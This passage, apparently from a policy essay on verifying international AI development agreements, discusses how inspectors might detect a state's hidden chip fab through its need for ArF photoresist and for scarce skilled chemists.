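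To avoid those audits, the state would need a hidden resist plant as well as a hidden fab. The plant could be small, since the reference fab uses only about 14 tonnes of resist a year, and from outside it might look like any other speciality chemical works, but the state would find it harder to account for the staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and suggests checking that they aren't working on secret projects. Chemists who can make ArF resist good enough for a 7-nanometre process are probably scarcer still, and inspectors could ask where the best of them now work.

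The objection is strongest for a state that already has a large chip industry, because it can train people and test materials in declared fabs before moving them to a hidden one. For such a state, inspectors can't take a year without suspicious deliveries as evidence that a hidden fab has stopped. They would have to assume it could keep running until its machines wore out. For a state with no resist industry, a year without suspicious deliveries would be much stronger evidence, because any hidden fab would by then be nearly out of usable resist unless it had found a supplier that inspectors had missed.
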